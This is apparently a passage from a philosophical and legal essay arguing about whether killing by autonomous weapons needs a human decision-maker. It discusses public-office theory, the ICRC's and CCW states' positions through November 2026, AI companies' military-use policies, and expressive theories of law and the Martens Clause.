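The third step has become harder to defend. Asaro thought that legal judgement required drawing insight from contradictory perspectives, and that no known computer system could do this. Language models now do something very similar when a user asks for the best case on each side of a dispute. The claim about responsibility has held up better, since no state can meaningfully punish a program or hold it accountable. The argument therefore depends more on whether anyone answers for the result than on whether the machine deliberates.

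### Judges and mandatory sentences

Heyns supports the argument with two comparisons from criminal law. In one, a computer writes judgments that lawyers can't distinguish from those of human judges. He expects people would still deny that a computer can dispense justice. He would let judges consult computers, but thinks a person has to make the final value judgments.

Asaro's reason for this is that human judgement is "constitutive of the system of justice", not just a way of reaching correct verdicts. He understands due process as a right to question the rules and how officials apply them, and to appeal to another person's reason and understanding.

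This account explains well what a defendant would lose, but the target of an air strike has none of these rights to begin with. Nobody tells him the charge or hears his defence, whether a human or a machine selects him. Heyns accepts that courts and armies differ, because soldiers are responding to an emergency. Only a more modest idea carries over from the courtroom, which is that a person should take responsibility for a decision this serious. Many people share that intuition, but their reluctance to accept computer judges may partly reflect doubt that computers would judge well.

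Heyns also compares autonomous weapons to mandatory death sentences, which he says many people regard as violating the right to life. Legislators who pass such a law, like the programmers of an autonomous weapon, decide in advance who will die, without knowing the circumstances of each case, such as whether a murderer was nineteen or had suffered years of abuse from the victim.

A mandatory death sentence and a computer judge have different faults. The mandatory sentence has a human author, possibly an elected one, but nobody considers the individual case. A weapon that attacks anything emitting a certain radar signal resembles it. A computer judge might consider every detail of the case, but no human makes the decision. A weapon that weighed hundreds of facts about each person would be closer to the computer judge.

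Only the case of the computer judge tests whether a human author matters in itself. Suppose a country replaced its mandatory death sentences with software that took into account everything a defendant could say in mitigation, and spared many people as a result. A defender of human authorship would have to explain why using the software was still wrong, and whether, and why, it was worse than the old law.

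### Deciding in the public's name

A theory of public office offers one explanation. In *The Case Against Privatization*, which discusses private prisons and mercenaries, Dorfman and Harel argue that private people can act in conformity with a state's order without executing it. Suppose a court sentences a thief to a year in prison and his neighbour locks him in a cellar for exactly a year. The thief has served the time the court ordered, but the state hasn't punished him. Dorfman and Harel think that mercenaries who fight exactly as a government tells them to are in a similar position. What they do isn't the state's act, so it doesn't count as fighting for the public good of the political community, which is what would justify the violence.

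An official must differ from a mercenary in more than uniform. Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, a critical review of later books on the subject, explains that Dorfman and Harel distinguish the two by the kind of fidelity required. An agent shows "fidelity by reason" when he carries out a task faithfully according to his own view of what is best. Dorfman and Harel require officials to show "fidelity by deference", which means deferring to the public's view.

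Deference requires more than a willingness to obey, because a state's instructions usually leave much undecided. Dorfman and Harel therefore add two requirements. Officials must belong to a community of practice, a group that works out together what is in the public interest. The practice must also have an "integrative form", meaning that politicians can guide and change it as it develops.

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli reaches a similar conclusion in *The Privatized State* (2020), which Volokh also reviews. Her argument covers any decision that changes other people's rights and duties. A private person who makes such a decision for someone else subjects him to her own will, but officials can avoid this by acting in the name of all. Cordelli argues that an agent must meet four conditions to act in someone's name.

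- **Authorisation:** the person represented has validly given the agent authority to do the act.
- **Intention:** the agent does it intentionally.
- **Included reasons:** the agent does it for reasons that the role doesn't rule out, as an official's role rules out private profit.
- **Domain:** the act falls within the area of authority that the person represented meant to grant, or that person later approves it.

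At least one court has accepted that it matters who uses force for the state. In 2009 Israel's Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed private prisons. According to Medina's *Constitutional Limits to Privatization*, all eight justices in the majority agreed that prisoners have a right not to be coerced by a private company's employees. Volokh adds that, on the court's reasoning, the law would have been invalid even if the company had treated prisoners better. But the court objected to the company's economic motives, which a machine does not have.

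### A machine compared with a mercenary

Suppose a state issues precise targeting rules, and a mercenary and an autonomous weapon both follow them fully. The mercenary works for pay and decides for himself what his contract requires. Dorfman and Harel point out that private contractors have a right to be left alone within the limits of their contract, even when the government thinks they are acting against the public interest. The weapon has no aims or contractual rights of its own, and the defence ministry can change its instructions without negotiating. If deference means replacing one's own judgement with the public's, the weapon meets that standard better than the mercenary does.

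An autonomous weapon does worse on the community-of-practice criterion, because it doesn't argue with colleagues about what the public interest requires. A supporter could answer that the officers, lawyers and engineers who write and test its rules form such a community, and that the weapon applies their conclusions.

Whether politicians can guide the weapon depends on its design. A ministry might update a whole fleet overnight but be unable to reach a submarine drone for a week. When critics of privatisation point to a defect, Volokh asks them to imagine a clever privatiser who writes a better contract. A clever engineer could likewise make the drone surface every few hours for instructions. An objection that this change would remove isn't an objection to machine decisions as such.

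Cordelli's conditions also distinguish the machine from the mercenary. A government can authorise the mercenary by contract, though Cordelli would question whether that contract was valid. Asaro denies that anyone can authorise a machine. The mercenary acts intentionally, but the machine presumably doesn't. He fails the condition about reasons because he fights for profit, while the machine has neither permitted nor forbidden reasons. In this example, both stay within their domain because they follow exact rules.

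The mercenary fails Cordelli's conditions because he brings a private will to the job, whereas the machine has no will at all. This is a problem for the theory, because the conditions are meant to protect people from being subject to someone else's private will, and a machine that followed public rules exactly wouldn't subject them to one. Either the conditions are stricter than their purpose requires, or the machine is only an instrument and the conditions apply to whoever uses it.

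The manufacturer's engineers may choose the training data and decide how certain the software must be before it classifies someone as a fighter. If nobody in the ministry reviews those choices, private employees have partly decided whom the state will kill. The argument against mercenaries then applies to the company, and it applies equally when the software only recommends targets to an officer who accepts them.

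Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, don't think algorithms can satisfy their theory, which requires decisions made in the public's name to be transparent, open to public participation and open to challenge. They think AI often fails these conditions for structural reasons that won't go away with time. The conditions suit decisions about taxes or welfare, which people can inspect and dispute. But armies keep their target lists secret and give nobody on them a chance to object, so most targeting by humans would fail as well. If public debate about the general rules of targeting is enough to make a soldier's decision public, debate about a weapon's rules could do the same for the weapon's decisions.

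Volokh raises a broader problem, and a serious one, for the theory of office. Juries help decide who goes to prison, although politicians may not guide them and one jury needn't be consistent with another. If their verdicts are legitimate, an official act doesn't always need the integrative form. Juries are much less of a problem for Asaro's requirement of human deliberation, because jurors are people who deliberate about the case in front of them, even though they hold no permanent office.

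### Who decides on each death

Asaro wants a human decision every time a weapon uses force. Heyns thinks someone must deliberate at some point in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily before each shot. On his view, a person's decision to authorise the weapon's use might be enough.

A legislature that votes for a war or pays for a weapon hasn't done enough to be the human author of a killing, because it has permitted killing without deciding whom to kill. When soldiers do the fighting, they and their commanders make the decisions the legislature left open. A commander who gives an order comes closer to being the author, but some orders leave much more undecided than others.

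A colonel orders aircraft to bomb a bridge at noon. She doesn't know who will be on it, but she has judged that the bridge is worth destroying and that the civilian deaths she expects are not excessive. The crews carry out her judgement. Another colonel sends an autonomous weapon into a district for three days to attack anyone taking a direct part in the fighting. Under the Red Cross guidance that Asaro describes, civilians take a direct part only if their act is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. If a villager tells some fighters which road a patrol has taken, the second colonel's order doesn't settle whether he is a lawful target. A soldier in the district would have to decide, but if the army sends only the weapon, the software's classification settles it.

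A person is therefore the author of a death to the extent that her decision settles who may be killed and why. If a commander orders a weapon to sink the enemy's warships in a given stretch of sea, and there is no real doubt about which ships those are, she has decided on each sinking about as fully as the first colonel decided on the bridge. If her order leaves a question of judgement open, it makes little sense to say the weapon follows the rules exactly, because the rules don't answer that question.

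This reading makes the argument narrower than Asaro intended, since it would allow some autonomous weapons. It would also count against some ordinary bombing orders. For example, if the first colonel chose the bridge because a program recommended it, and never asked why, she made little of the decision herself, even though she signed the order.

Citizens might try to give up their claim to a human author by voting for autonomous weapons. Cordelli argues that a democratic people can't authorise the loss of its capacity to govern itself, and she thinks widespread privatisation causes that loss. When a government pays others to do its work, its officials forget how to do it and eventually can't supervise the contractors. An army that left targeting to software for a generation could end up with no officers able to judge the quality of its targeting.

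One weapon wouldn't have this effect, and Cordelli accepts that small amounts of privatisation may do no harm. Dorfman and Harel (2015), in *Against Privatization as Such*, make the related claim that privatisation weakens the link between citizens and decisions and so erodes their sense of shared responsibility. Volokh replies that this depends on the facts, because citizens sometimes watch contractors more closely than they watch officials. The effect of weapons also depends on the facts. An army could keep training officers to choose targets, and a legislature that distrusts the software might examine it more carefully than it has ever examined its soldiers. The loss of control is a real danger, but it comes from using the weapons badly, and warning of it is different from claiming that each killing needs an author.

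### Policing and war

Asaro applies his principle to policing, border control and prisons as well as war. Heyns makes a stronger claim about policing. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), he argues that using unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement is an "affront to human dignity". Remotely operated robots are unmanned too, so his objection seems to cover some force that a human decides to use.

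The law gives good reason to demand more human judgement from the police than from armies. Heyns explains that human rights law requires police to leave a decision to kill until the last possible moment, when there is no other way to save a life. The law of war, by contrast, lets armies attack enemy soldiers because of their status. Someone can write a rule a year in advance that identifies enemy warships, but not one that determines whether a frightened man is about to drop his knife. The police also usually kill members of the public in whose name they act, so the person killed has the same complaint as other citizens.

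The theory of public office gives less clear support for requiring a human author when the state uses force to stop an attacker. Volokh notes that the law allows private people to defend themselves, sometimes with deadly force. If a bystander may shoot a gunman to save a room full of children, it is hard to see why a police robot that saved them would need an official to author the shot. Stopping an attacker doesn't seem to require the public's authority in the way that punishing him does.

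War is one of Dorfman and Harel's main examples of something only the state can do, but they limit this to wars fought for a state's own legitimate interests, such as self-defence. They think who fights doesn't matter in the same way in a humanitarian intervention, because its purpose doesn't depend on any particular state. So their theory could rule out mercenaries in a country's defence but accept them in a war to stop a genocide. The same would presumably apply to machines, though few people who object to autonomous weapons would make this distinction.

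The argument that a human must deliberate about the individual is strongest in policing, where whether a shot is lawful depends on what one person is doing at that moment. The argument that killing requires public authority is strongest for the decision to go to war. Neither argument gives much support to requiring a person to approve each shot at an enemy warship far from any civilians.

### An author and someone to blame

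A state can make someone, such as a colonel, legally liable for every wrongful death a weapon causes without giving anyone a larger part in deciding whom it kills. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* raises the possibility of assigning a responsible party in this way, but concedes that it might be unfair to that person.

If an autonomous weapon kills 100 enemy soldiers, all lawfully, no one has a wrongful death to answer for. But someone who thinks that state killing needs a human author will still ask who decided that those 100 people should die.

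Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare responsibility for autonomous weapons to responsibility for a bridge. A regulator sets how strong the bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If people die because one of them failed, whoever failed is to blame. But if the bridge meets a proper standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame. Regulators could likewise set how reliably a weapon must avoid noncombatants. Simpson and Müller think it could be permissible to use a weapon that attacked, say, one noncombatant for every 100 combatants, provided soldiers would put noncombatants at greater risk and no safer weapon was technically feasible. If everyone had done their job, nobody would be to blame for the noncombatant's death.

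This divides responsibility sensibly and involves plenty of human deliberation. But regulators who approve an error rate are deciding how much risk is acceptable, not deciding to kill anyone in particular. Simpson and Müller don't see this as a defect, because they think the main moral question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly.

They also deny that a weapon with nearly human autonomy would leave nobody responsible for unjust killings. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. That seems right, but he is responsible even for killings that a child decided on without his knowledge. A person can therefore be fully to blame for a killing without having decided on that particular killing.

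An organisation can give the person responsible for a decision a greater part in making it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, discuss "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost between officials and AI systems. They argue that these come from how people design the organisation and that introducing AI doesn't make them inevitable. An army could require a named officer to understand what a weapon responds to, choose where and when it operates, and refuse to use it if the orders leave too much undecided. The officer's decisions would then determine who might die. An officer who only signed a form could be blamed for the deaths without having made those decisions.

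Such an officer would satisfy Heyns's version of the argument, but not Asaro's, which requires a human decision before every use of force. If the machine performs better than humans, Asaro's version may lead to more deaths. The additional dead would often be civilians on the enemy's side, who can't vote in the attacking state and aren't part of the public whose authority the rule protects. Citizens can reasonably want their army's killings to be their own acts, but that is a poor reason to give a foreign family for a death the machine would have avoided.

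## The reasons that governments, the Red Cross and AI companies give

Official texts seldom distinguish between the reasons for human control. A diplomat who wants fewer civilian deaths and one who thinks killing by machine is undignified can support the same sentence, and asking for their reasons might only lead one of them to withdraw support. The difference would matter if machines became better at targeting than soldiers and states had to decide whether to keep the rule.

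### The Red Cross

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which followed a two-day meeting with outside experts, divided ethical objections to autonomous weapons into those about the limits of technology and those "independent of technological capability". The ICRC thought the second group might matter more for policy because nobody can predict how the technology will develop. The three objections it listed in the second group were that machines would take over decisions that humans are morally responsible for, undermine the dignity of the people they kill, and put soldiers farther from the fighting, which could make violence easier.

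The worry about distance is still instrumental, and human control may be only a way to secure responsibility. Dignity is the clearest intrinsic reason of the three because, as the ICRC explained, it matters how people are killed as well as whether they are. The ICRC also noted that earlier debates about weapons had focused on the weapons' effects, whereas this one was about "process as well as results".

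The ICRC concluded in its report that human control was needed both "to ensure compliance with international law and to satisfy ethical concerns". It thought the ethical concerns were most acute for weapons that target people directly, and that these concerns might rule those weapons out.

The ICRC's more recent papers also combine the two kinds of reason, but in different proportions. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a two-page appeal to governments, puts the ethical problem of "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines" third, after harm to people and difficulty in following the law. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the reasons it spells out all concern outcomes. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic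 combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC also warned that police forces might adopt them and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

Yet the ban it proposed would make developing or using these weapons "prohibited in all circumstances", with no exception for weapons that perform well. An absolute rule can make sense even when the reasons for it are not absolute, as with tear gas, and accuracy would not keep the weapons away from criminals. But a government whose weapon reliably recognised surrender could use the ICRC's first reason to argue against the ban.

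The same paper proposes restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops and stop being one before the weapon strikes, which is much less likely with a tank. This reason is clearly about outcomes, and it would be weaker if the weapon could tell when the soldiers had got off.

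In November 2026 the ICRC mostly framed its case as a demand for human control. On 12 November the ICRC (2026) urged states to ensure that the future of warfare "is not handed over to machines". *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026), issued during the CCW conference, called on states to preserve meaningful human control. Three days after the conference, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control", in the words of the ICRC's (2026) heading for her speech. Someone who cares only about civilian deaths or only about dignity could endorse all three demands.

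### Campaigners, the United Nations and the Vatican

Human Rights Watch also gives both kinds of reason. Its 2025 report, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, argued that autonomous weapons threaten the right to life and victims' right to a remedy, which are largely matters of error and accountability, and that they also violate human dignity. Its appeal before the conference, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), led with the instrumental reason that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". But in January, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the CCW's expert group for an explicit prohibition on systems that "inherently lack meaningful human control", a rule that doesn't depend on how well the systems perform.

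António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has given both kinds of reason. In July he gave an intrinsic one, calling it "morally repugnant" for machines to take a life without human control and judgement (Al-Monitor, 2026). In August he and Spoljaric gave an instrumental one when they warned against weapons that "make it easier to wage war" (Common Dreams).

The Holy See comes closest to a purely intrinsic position. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 in 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". A Vatican document of January 2025, *Antiqua et nova*, objected that autonomous weapons lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment". Neither objection depends on how often the machine is right. In his peace message for 2026, Francis's successor, Leo XIV, accused political and military leaders of evading responsibility by delegating decisions about life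 and death to machines. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that by November he was among those calling for strong, legally binding rules.

### Putting dignity first

Rosert and Sauer advise putting dignity first, which is the kind of reason the Vatican gives. Campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions succeeded by showing that these weapons kill civilians indiscriminately. The same argument is riskier against autonomous weapons, because a government that accepts it may respond by paying for better sensors and more tests.

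Their reasoning about distinction is sound, but dignity has drawbacks as a leading argument. Earlier campaigns could point to civilians killed by mines, which was evidence that anyone could understand, but a combatant killed lawfully by a machine looks much like one killed lawfully by a soldier. Governments can also reject a moral claim more easily than a rule they have already signed. A coalition can put dignity first and still use the legal arguments, so that it has one left if the other fails.

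### The expert group's text

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems gives an instrumental reason for human control. In the December 2025 version of its text, it wrote that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to ensure" that the weapons comply with international law. A state whose weapon complied reliably without supervision could argue that very little control was appropriate in its context. The group left some room for other reasons by asking states to ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" and by repeating the Martens Clause, which appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

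The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), summarising an investigation by *The Washington Post*, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day. They removed the provision on ethical considerations, a requirement that people review targets chosen by AI before an attack, and a requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable. The predictability and reliability requirement had already disappeared from the December version and returned in the July draft.

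After the ethical provision was deleted, the main stated purpose of control was legal compliance. The group's Dutch chair described the requirement that way when he presented the report, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria complained at the meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. But the two countries also cut safeguards against unpredictable weapons, which are more likely to hit civilians. Those safeguards serve a purely instrumental purpose, so the edits don't show that the two countries object only to intrinsic reasons.

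Russia accepts the instrumental reason for human control but sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate called human control important for ensuring compliance with the law of war, but said states should choose its forms for themselves. He also said autonomous weapons had big advantages for complying with that law.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. Its stated aim is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, so its reason for requiring human judgment is based on outcomes. The directive allows the military to field certain autonomous weapons, including ones that attack people, once senior officials have confirmed, among other things,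 that testing has shown the weapons will work as intended against an enemy trying to defeat them.

### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's member states then met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. At about two o'clock on the final morning, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three both were gone, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

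The expert group has until the end of 2028 to do this, and the instrument's legal force is still undecided. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, and The News International lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the opponents of binding rules. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the mandate a significant step forward.

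The campaigners' count of 98 states includes some that are only open to negotiating a binding instrument. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) counts only states willing to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Neither count shows why these states want human control.

One dispute at the conference concerned a draft, reported by Løvold, under which the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Existing law does not expressly require a human to make the decision to attack. An instrument that only codified this law could therefore require human control as a means of complying with it, but requiring human control for the sake of dignity would almost certainly need a new rule.

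### What AI companies refuse to do

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused in February 2026 to let the US military use them in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" and that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't exist yet. He added that the weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. Better engineering and supervision could remove both of his reasons for refusing.

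A month earlier, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had worried that governments, including democratic ones, might turn autonomous weapons against their own people. More accurate weapons would not remove this danger, so this reason is more durable. It is still instrumental, because it concerns the weapons' effects.

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal. Under the wording OpenAI published, the military may not use its systems to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause contains no separate reason for human control, because it depends on whatever requirement the government has adopted. The Pentagon's directive doesn't require approval of each strike, so the clause doesn't guarantee it either. OpenAI also pointed to a technical limit, saying it would supply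 its models only through the cloud and not for installation on weapons.

Until February 2025, Google's AI principles excluded weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, even if a human controlled them. Google then replaced that pledge with more general commitments, including "appropriate human oversight". None of the three companies treats a human decision as something owed to the person who is killed.

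### How the reason would change the rule

A rule meant only to prevent unlawful deaths should allow a weapon that prevents them better than soldiers do. The invented clauses below show how other reasons lead to different wording.

| Invented clause | Reason it suits | Effect once machines outperform soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon may select and attack people only if trials show that it breaks the law of war no more often than soldiers would. | Fewer unlawful deaths | The weapon becomes lawful |
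| No state may use a weapon that selects and attacks people. States will review this rule every five years. | Fewer unlawful deaths, with distrust of the trials or fear of misuse | The ban stays until states agree to lift it |
| A person who knows why the targets are lawful must decide whom a weapon may attack. | Dignity or public authority | Nothing changes |
| The same, except where it would cause many more civilian deaths. | Dignity or public authority as a pro tanto reason | The rule gives way if the difference is large |

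Under the first clause, somebody would have to run the trials, and a state is unlikely to show outsiders how its weapon recognises people. The second clause avoids that problem, but it could stay in force after the reason for it had gone. If states could lift the ban only by consensus, which is how they make decisions in the CCW, one government could keep it in place after all the others had concluded that it was leading to more deaths.

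The third clause restricts people more than the other clauses do, and machines less. It would forbid an officer to approve a list of names without knowing why they were on it, but could allow an autonomous weapon to attack an enemy unit that a commander had identified. The provision on reviewing AI-chosen targets, which the United States and Russia removed in September, would have supported such a rule if the reviewers had enough information to judge the targets.

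Negotiators might put the reason for requiring human control in the preamble rather than the operative clause. The reason would still have some effect, because international lawyers interpret a treaty in light of its purpose, which they look for partly in the preamble. If the preamble mentioned only the protection of civilians, a state with a very accurate weapon could argue for a narrow reading of "meaningful human control". That argument would be much weaker against a ban that applied "in all circumstances".

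## What a legal requirement of human control expresses

A government may want a law requiring human control even if its soldiers would keep that control without one. People often say that such a law would send a message about the worth of human life. Expressive theories of law are meant to explain how a law can carry such a message, and why the message should matter apart from the law's effect on what people do.

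### Attitudes in law

In *Expressive Theories of Law*, Anderson and Pildes define expression as the way an action or statement shows a state of mind. The people acting need not have that state of mind. Lawmakers who deny black citizens the vote only to please white voters may feel no contempt for black citizens, but the law they pass expresses it.

Anderson and Pildes call the resulting wrong an expressive harm. If the wind blows your neighbours' empty bottles onto your lawn, you have litter to pick up. If the neighbours throw the bottles there, you have the same litter, but they have also shown disregard for you. A state can wrong people in the same way through the principles it acts on.

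Lawmakers' intentions don't settle what a law expresses, and neither do the feelings of the people affected or even public opinion. Anderson and Pildes argue that American businessmen who routinely complimented female colleagues on their looks were insulting them before most people noticed, because the compliments broke the norms of professional conduct that men followed among themselves. But an action has a certain meaning only if people could recognise that meaning by examining their own practices closely enough.

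What an action expresses also depends on the reason for it. A man might stay away from his mother's hospital bed to avoid infecting her or because he dislikes hospitals, and only the second reason is callous. An army might adopt autonomous weapons because they kill fewer civilians or because they cost less than soldiers. If it really is trying to protect civilians, its choice expresses concern for them and doesn't obviously express contempt for enemy fighters. An army that claims this motive but never tests whether the weapons spare civilians is probably using it as a pretext.

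Anderson and Pildes also argue that ignoring what happens to people is one way of failing to care about them. A government that required human control, knowing that more civilians would die as a result, would have to explain what attitude it was expressing towards those civilians. The theory allows for an intrinsic justification of human control, but it could also count against human control when machines would do better than humans.

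### Respect and influence

People who value a law for its message may mean that states owe people treatment that expresses respect, whatever its further effects, or that laws change behaviour by changing what people regard as normal. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the second claim in the 1990s. For example, the police rarely enforce laws that require people to clean up after their dogs, but these laws can still change what neighbours expect of one another. A treaty on human control might similarly make officers reluctant to ask for autonomous weapons and engineers reluctant to build them.

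The claim about influence justifies the requirement by its effects, which could be harmful. If machines spared more civilians than soldiers did, the same reluctance would keep armies from using the safer weapon. Only the claim about respect justifies the requirement for its own sake.

Costa Rica has no army, so if it passed a law requiring human control of weapons in war, the law could affect attacks only by influencing other countries. On Anderson and Pildes's theory, the claim about respect doesn't give Costa Rica a better reason to pass it. They deny that we should try to maximise the amount of respect expressed in the world. They compare expressive principles to the rules of grammar, which govern how we speak but don't tell us to produce as many correct sentences as possible. On their theory, the duty to express respect is mainly a constraint on what states do, so it matters most for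 states that kill. It requires those states to keep a human in control only if killing by machine is disrespectful.

### Disrespect by convention

Sparrow's fallback argument, which relies on convention, gives a reason to think it is. It has four steps.

1. Even when we may kill our enemies, we must not treat them with disrespect.
2. Shared social understandings partly determine what counts as disrespect.
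3. Most people understand killing someone by robot as deeply disrespectful.
4. So killing people by robot is disrespectful, at least while that understanding lasts.

Sparrow supports the second step mainly with the example of how people treat corpses. Views about what counts as mutilating a body differ between societies and change over time, but he thinks the duty to respect even an enemy's corpse is much more stable. In 2005, American soldiers in Afghanistan burned the bodies of two Taliban fighters. Cremation is ordinary in the United States, but Islam forbids it, and many Afghans were outraged. A convention can therefore make an act disrespectful even if it would be harmless elsewhere.

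When the bodies were burned, the conventions that mattered were those of the dead men and their community. For the third step, however, Sparrow relies on a survey of Americans, whose army is more likely to use autonomous weapons than to face them. And respondents may oppose the weapons because they fear malfunctions rather than because of any view about respect.

If Anderson and Pildes are right, it would not be enough for a large majority to believe that machine killing is disrespectful. That claim would also have to fit with the community's other practices. Some support it. For example, we leave traps and poison to kill rats, but expect a person to decide before anyone goes to prison. Others, such as navies' long and largely uncontroversial use of homing torpedoes, count against it.

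### How much weight a convention has

Even if the convention exists and armies have a reason to follow it, that reason could be weak. A medic who normally respects a custom against touching women outside his family should ignore it if a woman is bleeding to death. We follow conventions of respect because people matter, so it would be strange to follow them when people would die as a result. The same reasoning applies if soldiers would kill 100 civilians where machines would kill 20.

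Conventions can justify serious risks, though. Soldiers risk their lives to recover the bodies of dead comrades, and many people admire them for it. But those soldiers share the convention and can expect their comrades to do the same for them. Civilians who die because an army won't use a more accurate weapon have usually not agreed to any such arrangement.

We have little reason to respect some conventions. According to a well-known story, the Earl of Suffolk knighted a French squire in 1429 to avoid surrendering to a man of lower rank. The French had no duty to send someone of higher rank to capture him. Anyone who opposes autonomous weapons on grounds of convention has to show that being killed by a machine is more like having one's corpse mutilated than like surrendering to someone of lower rank.

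Conventions also change once a weapon is common. Sparrow accepts that if the campaign for a ban fails, people may get used to robots killing people, as they got used to artillery and submarines. His argument would then no longer hold. In Ethics & International Affairs' *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect* (2016), he contrasts submarines, which many people once considered deeply unethical, with poison gas, which public outrage helped to outlaw. He thinks people could come to accept killer robots or to condemn them. He says that people who don't want the weapons to become normal should try, while the question is still open, to "solidify" the view that such killing is disrespectful.

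The argument from convention can't by itself justify the effort to preserve the convention. It gives armies a reason to avoid machine killing while people regard it as an insult, but no reason to keep people thinking so, since nobody would be insulted if the convention disappeared. Preserving it requires another reason, such as the danger of cheaper wars or the claim that machine killing is disrespectful whatever people think. If the convention were causing more civilian deaths, that would be a reason to help end it.

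### The Martens Clause and public conscience

The Martens Clause might give public revulsion at autonomous weapons legal weight even without a new treaty on them. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed the clause at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference. According to Human Rights Watch, the great powers wanted a treaty that set out the rights of occupying armies, while smaller states thought the proposed rules didn't protect civilians enough. Martens's compromise allowed people who resisted an occupation to claim some protection even where the treaty gave them none.

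In cases that no treaty addresses, the modern form of the Martens Clause protects civilians and combatants under principles derived from custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of public conscience". Sparrow describes three readings of the clause in a post published by the ICRC (2017).

| Reading | What the clause does | Effect if public conscience rejects machine killing |
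|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Reminds states that customary law still binds them | None, unless custom already forbids it |
| Moderate | Guides the interpretation of existing rules | Courts should resolve doubtful rules in favour of human control |
| Broad | Is a source of law in its own right | Machine killing may already be illegal |

Powerful states have usually preferred the narrow reading. Human Rights Watch objects that it makes the words about humanity and conscience redundant, since the clause mentions custom separately. This is a good objection, but it doesn't establish the broad reading, because the words aren't redundant under the moderate reading defended by the jurist Antonio Cassese either. Under that reading, the clause helps courts interpret unclear rules. For example, the law of war requires precautions from "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A court unsure whether "those"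 had to be human beings could use the clause to conclude that they did.

Both the moderate and the broad readings require someone to find out what public conscience demands. In 2018 Human Rights Watch relied on opinion polls, expert statements and government positions. Sparrow distrusts polls for this purpose because nobody can reliably survey the whole world, answers depend on the wording of the question, and most people know little about the weapons. He is also wary of experts because many come from the countries developing the weapons and have close ties to those countries' armed forces.

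Sparrow distinguishes "the conscience of the public", which is merely the sum of people's opinions, from "the public conscience", which is what people conclude after an open debate where they must give one another reasons. Reading the clause in the second sense makes it more credible as a source of law, but less useful for turning revulsion into a prohibition. A custom about corpses can make an act insulting even if nobody can give a reason for the custom. Under Sparrow's account, however, revulsion at autonomous weapons would have to survive the objection that they killed fewer civilians. If it did, the prohibition would rest mostly on the reasons that persuaded people, rather than on the revulsion itself.

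### Blinding lasers and landmines

States have banned weapons partly because of what using them was taken to mean, and the ban on blinding lasers is the best example. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that no country was yet mass-producing them, and that the Red Cross described an American soldier blinded in the 1991 Gulf War as one of the first known victims. CCW states adopted the ban in October 1995. According to a Red Cross statement in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that states had outlawed a weapon before its use on the battlefield.

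There were almost no casualties, so supporters of the ban often appealed to conscience. In 1991, Louise Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer, urged states to take the Martens Clause into account. The European Parliament called deliberate blinding "abhorrent", and the Red Cross welcomed the ban as a "victory of civilization over barbarity". Before the ban, Human Rights Watch reported that American military lawyers had concluded that deliberately blinding soldiers was lawful and caused no unnecessary suffering.

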